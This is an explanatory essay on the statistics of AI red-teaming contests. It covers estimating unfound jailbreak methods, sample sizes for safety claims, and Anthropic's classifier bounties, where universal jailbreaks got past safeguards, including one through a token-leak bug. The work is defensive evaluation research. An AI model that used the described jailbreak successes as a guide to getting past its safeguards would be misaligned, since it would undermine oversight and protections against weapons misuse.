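Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the ones in their traps. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of inputs to look for bugs. Böhme argues that rare discoveries contain almost all the information about what is still missing. If the traps keep catching species that appear only once, there are probably many more to find, but if every species has turned up several times, few are left.

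A contest can be treated like an ecological survey, with methods as the species and entrants as the traps. The organiser makes a table with a row for each method and a column for each entrant, and marks which methods each entrant found. A method that one person used 63 times gets one mark, because counting attempts would make it look common when only one entrant had thought of it.

Suppose 400 entrants found 120 methods. Of these methods, 60 had only one finder each, 20 had two, and 40 had three or more. If those 40 averaged five finders each, the table contains 60 + 40 + 200 = 300 marks.

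#### The chance that the next find is new

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, uses the methods with a single finder. Before that person found it, each of these methods was unknown. The chance that the next mark in the table belongs to a new method is therefore about

methods with one finder / all marks = 60 / 300 = 20%

The organiser can also divide by the number of entrants. One more person like the first 400 would add about 60 / 400 = 0.15 new methods, so finding one new method would take six or seven more people. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same approach and notes that Good-Turing works for any mixture of common and rare species.

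This is a better guide than the time since the last discovery. Böhme found that the waiting time between discoveries in a fuzzing run could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. Three days without a new break at the end of a contest are similarly weak evidence that no breaks are left to find.

#### The number still missing

The Chao estimator estimates how many methods nobody found. Suppose every method is equally easy to find, each entrant has only a small chance of finding any given method, and each method has λ finders on average. Then the number of methods with one finder is λ times the number with none, and the number with two is λ/2 times the number with one.

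In the example, 20 methods have two finders and 60 have one, so λ/2 = 20/60 and λ = 2/3. The number with no finder is then 60 divided by 2/3, or 90. Written in one step:

estimated total = methods found + (number with one finder)² / (2 × number with two finders)

= 120 + 60² / (2 × 20) = 210

The contest has found 120 of an estimated 210 methods, a coverage of 57%. This is consistent with the Good-Turing result because the missing 43% are mostly rare and would make up only about 20% of what a similar crowd would find next. If no method has exactly two finders, the organiser can replace the fraction with Q(Q − 1)/2, where Q is the number of methods with one finder.

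Böhme also gives a formula for predicting what further searching would find. It implies that another 400 similar entrants would find about 44 of the 90 missing methods. The organiser can compare the cost of a second contest with the value of finding those methods. Ecologists advise against predicting beyond a doubling of the original effort.

#### Why the total is probably higher

Methods are never equally easy to find. If they were, only about five methods in the example would have three or more finders, but 40 do. Some methods are evidently much easier to find than others, and the ones nobody found are probably the hardest. Chao proved that, apart from random variation, differences in difficulty can only make the true total larger than the formula's estimate. Statisticians therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound on the total, which makes the 57% an upper bound on coverage.

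One of Böhme's fuzzing runs shows that the estimate can be too high or too low. After 12 hours, the tool had found 4,944 different paths through an image-processing program. It had taken 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the formula gave a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the tool had found about 5,100 paths and the estimate had fallen to about 5,200. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, so the second estimate was too low. The first was apparently too high, because almost no new paths were appearing by then.

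Böhme attributes such errors partly to learning, because the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successes. Some runs seemed to level off and then suddenly found hundreds more paths. People learn too, so new findings in a contest can level off until somebody has a new idea. The fuzzing runs also had tens of millions of inputs or more, while a contest has a few hundred people, many of whom barely take part. An estimate from a contest will therefore be much less precise, and the organiser should publish it with a confidence interval.

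### How copying and unequal skill distort the estimate

The Chao formula assumes that entrants search independently. If they don't, the number of methods with two finders can be badly wrong. The contest found the same 120 methods in each row of this table.

| What happened | One finder | Two finders | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone searched alone and reported everything | 60 | 20 | 210 | 57% |
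| One friend copied each of 20 rare methods | 40 | 40 | 140 | 86% |
| Ten second finders didn't bother to report | 70 | 10 | 365 | 33% |

Copying makes a contest look more complete than it is, and ten entrants using the same AI model have a similar effect. First-finder prizes are likely to cause the missing reports in the last row, because the second finder earns nothing. An organiser who uses such prizes should estimate coverage from the full logs of attempts, not from payment claims.

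Differences in skill can push the estimate either way. Suppose 100 methods exist, all equally easy, and a star entrant has a 50% chance of finding each one. The other entrants are much weaker, and an average of 0.25 of them find any given method. The contest will find about 61 methods, of which about 49 will have one finder and 11 will have two. The formula gives a total of about 170 because so many of the star's finds have no second finder. Using only the other entrants' results would give about 100, which is correct.

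If the strongest attacker can find methods that no one else can, the other contestants' results won't include those methods. An estimate of how many methods exist will therefore be too low if it uses only the other contestants' results. An organiser can't know how many attackers like this didn't enter the contest.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a way to check an estimator without knowing the true maximum coverage. The size of the sampling unit shouldn't change the estimate much, so they plan to compare estimates from, for example, 15-minute and 60-minute blocks of fuzzing. If the estimates differ by more than their margins of error, the estimator is probably unreliable.

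A contest organiser can do the same by combining entrants into random groups of two or five and recalculating. It also helps to combine people who may have shared ideas, such as teammates, friends or users of the same AI tool. In the copying example, treating each pair of friends as one unit would raise the estimate from 140 back to 210.

### Recomputing without the top entrants

The most direct way to see how much coverage depends on a few people is to delete the top entrant's column from the table of methods and recount how many people found each method. A method that only this entrant found disappears, and one that this entrant and one other person found now has a single finder. The organiser then repeats the count without the top five entrants and without the top ten. These invented results continue the example.

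| Entrants included | Methods found | One finder | Two finders | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 210 | 57% |
| Without the top one | 96 | 42 | 19 | 142 | 68% |
| Without the top five | 70 | 30 | 16 | 98 | 71% |
| Without the top ten | 58 | 24 | 14 | 79 | 74% |

Removing the top five attackers raises estimated coverage from 57% to 71%, even though the contest finds 42% fewer methods. Without those five, the organiser would have reported that about 98 methods existed, but the full field found 120. The full field's estimate of 210 could be too low for the same reason, if five equally unusual people never entered. In a case like this, the organiser should report the number of methods found and how much it falls without the top five, and give little weight to the coverage estimate.

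The organiser should also remove five people at random, many times. Any removal loses something, and the random removals show how much loss to expect. It helps to rank entrants for this test once by total breaks and once by the number of methods nobody else found, because someone with few breaks may have supplied a widely reusable method.

Gray Swan's public leaderboard allows a rough version of the test for the 2025 agent contest, using targets instead of methods. The top five entrants each broke all 924 targets that apparently counted, so removing the first-ranked entrant doesn't change coverage. Without the top five, coverage is at least 98%, because the sixth-ranked entrant alone broke 910 targets. Without the top ten, it is at least 81%, because the 11th-ranked entrant broke 751, and the rest of the field probably broke most of the others.

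Coverage of methods can depend on far fewer people than coverage of posted targets. In the indirect prompt injection contest, removing four people would eliminate four of the five reusable attack families, even if others had broken all the same targets in different ways.

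## How large a sample a safety claim needs

When a contest produces few breaks, the developer may want to claim that its system is safe. If most of the attempts came from 50 people, that claim is based on a small sample of attackers, even if they made hundreds of thousands of attempts over thousands of hours.

The unit to count depends on the claim. A claim that 1% of attempts succeed is about attempts, and a claim that a break takes 30 hours is about working time. A claim that hardly anyone can defeat a developer's safeguards is about people, so its sample size is the number of people who seriously tried.

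### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's replies for dangerous content. Its first large test of them, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. It estimated that 183 were active, counting anyone who sent at least 15 queries and was blocked at least three times.

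Over two months, participants in Anthropic's contest looked for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer was scored against a list of expected details and passed if it got at least half the score of an average answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

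The headline figure for this test, more than 3,000 hours, is conservative. Anthropic's central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic excluded it because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged a reply. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but the error was a weakness in the system participants were attacking.

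#### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an improved version for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

Anthropic judged that one of the four entrants used a universal jailbreak. It called another's method borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of one answer and change the prompt considerably for some other questions. The other two answered every question without a universal method. The number of successes is therefore one, two or four, depending on how success is defined.

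Two days into the demo, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won these prizes. Anthropic also gave two other entrants $25,000 between them, for a total of $55,000.

#### The 2026 follow-up

The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes bounties on four more systems, again with eight questions. It counts an attack that passes on more than five questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

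| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads requests and replies together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in full detail |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic considers this version the most robust of the four, but the difference could be chance. A single discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate for the previous generation. This calculation also treats the attempts as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

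The bounty on the two-stage version shows more clearly that a contest can miss existing weaknesses. It produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

#### Newer claims about Claude Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, someone claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Whether such a claim counts against a developer depends on the definition of success, which is a good reason to publish that definition in advance.

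Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic later added a classifier that blocks the technique that led to US export controls on the model in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of independent attempts got through, someone who made 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops techniques that nobody has tried on it.

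### Why the tests can't be pooled

Adding the first test to the demo and reporting one universal jailbreak among 522 people would be misleading, because the two groups attacked different systems. The first group attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. The demo used an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A system that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests should be harder to jailbreak, so the prototype's results are weak evidence about a system that people would want to use.

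The two counts of people also leave out different groups. The 183 people in the first test had all met a minimum level of activity. The demo's results chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so that count apparently excludes anyone who tried the question and never passed.

The conditions also differed. Demo entrants could check their answers with an automatic grader, while most participants in the first test could resubmit only once after feedback. For the last two systems in the 2026 paper, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave entrants the old ones with their scoring rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Any of these differences could explain a change in the number of discoveries.

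Developers can't repeat a large contest for every release. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic relies partly on large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers and partly on newer tests of versions close to release. A developer can make the older evidence more useful by running every earlier successful attack on the new version. This shows whether the old weaknesses remain, but not whether the update introduced new ones.

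### How many people a panel needs

Suppose an organiser had invited 20 people at random from a population like the demo's. Four in 339 people in the demo passed every level, so the chance that any one invitee could not is 335/339. The chance that none of the 20 could pass every level is (335/339)^20, or 79%.

If a share p of people can succeed, the chance that a panel of n includes none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the panel size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one:

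n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small

| Share who can succeed | Chance that a panel of 20 includes none | Panel for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 339, as for all eight levels | 79% | About 250 |
| 1 in 339, as for a universal jailbreak | 94% | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 10, an assumed share among experts | 12% | About 30 |

These panel sizes are rough because they are based on so few successes. With four successes among 339 people, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.3% to 3%, which implies a panel of 100 to more than 900 people. With one success, the implied panel size ranges from about 180 to 40,000. Counting people who never passed the first question would lower the shares and require larger panels.

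Targeted recruitment reduces the number of people needed more than anything else an organiser can do. In the last row of the table, 30 targeted recruits replace 250 or 1,000 random volunteers. Anthropic recruited this way in May 2025, when it ran an invite-only bounty for people with experience in red teaming or finding jailbreaks (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The results of the experts who broke the two-stage system also suggest that choosing attackers well can matter more than recruiting many, though their tools and effort may explain part of their success.

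The 1 in 10 figure is an assumption, and an organiser rarely knows how much selection has raised the share. The panel also has to be larger if the experts tend to attack in the same way.

### What zero successes can show

If n people all fail, the same formula, solved for p, gives the largest plausible share at the 95% level, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

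In Anthropic's first test, none of the 183 active people found a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the share of such people who could find one is 3/183, or about 1.6%. If the share were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance that all 183 would fail. The true share may be well below 1.6%, or zero.

The first test and the demo therefore don't contradict each other. If 1 in 339 people could find a universal jailbreak, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 people in the first test would fail.

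| Claim about people like the entrants | People who must try and fail |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% can succeed | 60 |
| Fewer than 1% can succeed | 300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 can succeed | 3,000 |

The rule assumes that anyone able to succeed would have done so during the test. If they had only a 50% chance of succeeding in the time available, the limit from the first test would double to 3.3%. The rule also assumes that the entrants resemble the attackers the developer is worried about. Anthropic selected people partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible for a bounty but makes them less representative of criminals.

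#### Zero in 300,000 chats

If nobody had succeeded in the demo, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% of people, or 1 in 100,000 of the demo's 300,000 chats. The second limit sounds far more reassuring, but it would apply only to a chat drawn at random from the same mixture of people and methods. Entrants averaged about 900 chats each, many of them presumably variations on an idea that didn't work.

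An attacker who finds a working method can use it repeatedly, so the chance that such an attacker exists matters more than the average success rate across randomly drawn chats. If 339 people make 300,000 attempts and all fail, the sample size for estimating that chance is 339, or effectively fewer if people shared ideas.

#### Hours and early stopping

Hours are a better measure of effort than chats, but the total doesn't show how long each person spent. The demo averaged about 11 hours per person and the first test about 26. In the 2026 follow-up, the four attacks that got the previous-generation system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours by the finders' own estimates, and the one that did so on its replacement took 100. For the same total hours, 300 people working ten hours each could miss an attack that 30 people working 100 hours each would have found.

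If a universal jailbreak on the production version also takes 100 hours, the 1,736 hours of testing amount to at most 17 complete searches. Seventeen failed searches would rule out only success rates above about 16% per search. This is just an illustration, since the 100 hours come from a single discovery on another system, but it shows why more than a thousand hours of testing can be weak evidence.

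The demo also shows the danger of stopping early. If it had ended after five days with 339 failures, the rule of three would have put the share of people who could pass every level below 0.9%, but two days later 1.2% had done so. That limit would have been valid only for success within five days. Some entrants may have succeeded late because Anthropic announced prizes partway through, and others because they needed more time to work out the hardest questions.

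### When attempts are the sample

Attempts are the right unit for an attack success rate, but they aren't independent. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts succeeded (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%) in scenarios where an agent uses tools such as email or shopping software. The standard formula gives an interval of this width for about 90,000 independent attempts, so Dziemian and colleagues appear to have treated every attempt as independent.

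Entrants reuse their methods, so one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the outcomes of one person's attempts are no more alike than those of different people's attempts, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails.

#### Deriving the design effect

Let n be the number of attempts and v the variance of a single one, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. If all the attempts were independent, the variance of the total number of breaks would be nv. But every pair of attempts by the same person adds some covariance. A person with m attempts has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each contributes ρv. Adding these up over everyone gives

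variance of the total = nv + ρv × sum of m(m − 1)

Dividing by nv gives the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (sum of m² / n − 1)

The effective number of contributors, E, is n² divided by the sum of m². The formula therefore simplifies to

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n/E − 1)

For this contest, E is at most 64, based on the top 50 entrants' share of the activity. If that also holds for the tool-use scenarios, n/E is about 1,400. Assuming ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 15. This makes the interval 3.9 times as wide (the square root of 15), from about 4.3% to 5.4%.

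| Assumed within-person correlation | Design effect | 95% interval for the 4.82% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 4.6% to 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 4.3% to 5.4% |
| 0.05 | 71 | 3.6% to 6.0% |

Here, even a correlation of 0.01 means that individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around the average of 4.8%. That is a modest spread for a contest with both beginners and experts. At 0.05, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. An organiser with the logs can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it.

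At a correlation of 0.01, the margin of error is now about 0.54 percentage points. Unlimited further attempts from the same people would reduce it only to 0.52. Halving the margin would take about four times as many equally active people.

Even a correct interval describes only the average success rate of attempts in that contest. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because entrants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. But those rates also include failures by unskilled entrants, so a skilled attacker could well succeed more often.

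### Resampling by person

The design-effect formula requires a value for the correlation, but resampling avoids this by using the logs directly. The organiser bundles each person's attempts together, then draws as many bundles as there were people. Each bundle goes back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The organiser then calculates the attack success rate for the drawn bundles. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates gives an interval.

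With 464 entrants, each one is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If the rate drops sharply whenever one particular entrant is missing, the interval will be wide, as it should be. Teammates and people who shared attacks should be resampled together.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model during the contest, and they recommend repeated runs combined with bootstrapping, or resampling. An organiser needs to repeat attacks to see how much the result depends on the model's randomness, and to resample by person to see how much it depends on who took part.

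Resampling works poorly when two or three people supply nearly all the data, and it can't include an attacker who never entered the contest.

#### Comparing two models

Suppose ten people each make 100 attempts on model A and 100 on model B. Nine of them find two breaks on each model. The tenth finds 32 on A and two on B. The attack success rates are 5% for A and 2% for B.

If the organiser treats all the attempts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, and model B looks clearly safer. If the organiser resamples by person instead, the tenth entrant is missing from 35% of the resamples, the two models have equal rates in those, and the interval widens to 0 to 9 points. The data show that A has a weakness somebody can exploit, but not that most attackers would do better against A than against B.

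The same issue affects close rankings in published contests. In the indirect prompt injection contest, 1.0% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If each model received 20,000 attempts, roughly the contest's average, and the attempts were independent, the interval for the difference would be 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. With 64 effective contributors and a correlation of 0.01, the interval becomes −0.1 to 0.7, so the order could be due to chance.

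Large differences are still clear after the same correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, and the correction only widens the interval from about ±0.4 to ±0.8 points.

These corrections treat the two models' errors as unrelated. When the same people attack both models, a strong group raises both rates, so the estimated difference between the rates can be more precise than the corrections imply. Resampling accounts for this if each bundle contains a person's attempts on both models.

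### Extrapolating to rare failures

A developer may need to know about failures too rare to appear in any practical test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to predict some of them. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful reply, so a prompt that produces none in a test may still produce one if someone sends it thousands of times.

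The method estimates this probability for each prompt in a test set, then fits a trend to the ten highest values. The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the highest probability for any of the prompts.

Suppose the best of 100 prompts typically has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success and the best of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is as follows.

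| Number of prompts | Chance of success for the best one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the most effective prompt, the forecast was too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes much more computation.

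In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate of rare harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, if 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals.

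Their results also show why one refusal is weak evidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave a harmful reply to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Harmless-looking rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude.

#### When a new attacker brings a new method

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but they could not check this.

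These assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary use, or for an automated attacker that keeps producing prompts in the same way, but they don't fit a contest that someone new can enter at any time. Suppose the prompts in the table all use one method, and a newcomer has another that works half the time. The forecast of 1 in 60 may be accurate for 100,000 prompts that use the old method, but the newcomer's first prompt has a far better chance of succeeding.

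Estimating the number of unseen methods helps only if future attackers resemble past entrants. An organiser can test the extrapolation by using the first half of a contest to forecast what newcomers will achieve in the second. It also helps to bring in a few experts or a new automated attacker after everyone else has stopped making progress. If they quickly find something new, the earlier attempts failed mainly because of who was making them.

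### What to disclose

A contest report should give readers enough information to work out these limits for themselves. It should include:

- the exact model and safeguards, how often they refuse ordinary requests, and any changes since the test
- how many people applied, gained admission and made a serious attempt, and the definition of a serious attempt
- the distribution of attempts and hours per person, including people with no breaks, and how the organiser estimated the hours
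- how the organiser recruited people, which of them worked together, and what automated tools they used
- what entrants knew about the system and what feedback they received
- the prizes, with the dates of any changes
- the success criteria, the judges' error rate, near misses, and any reports the organiser excluded, with reasons
- when each important break occurred and how long it took to find
- intervals from resampling by person, and the results without the top one, five and ten entrants
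- any breaks that people found outside the contest.

The judges' error rate matters most when successes are rare. In the public demo, Anthropic found that rerunning its automatic grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, since correcting a single mistake there could have raised the number of successes from four to five.

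The report should also state its main claim in the unit that the evidence supports. In Anthropic's first test that unit is people, so the claim could read: "None of the 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 26 hours each, found a universal jailbreak. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.6% of similar people could find one under the same conditions."
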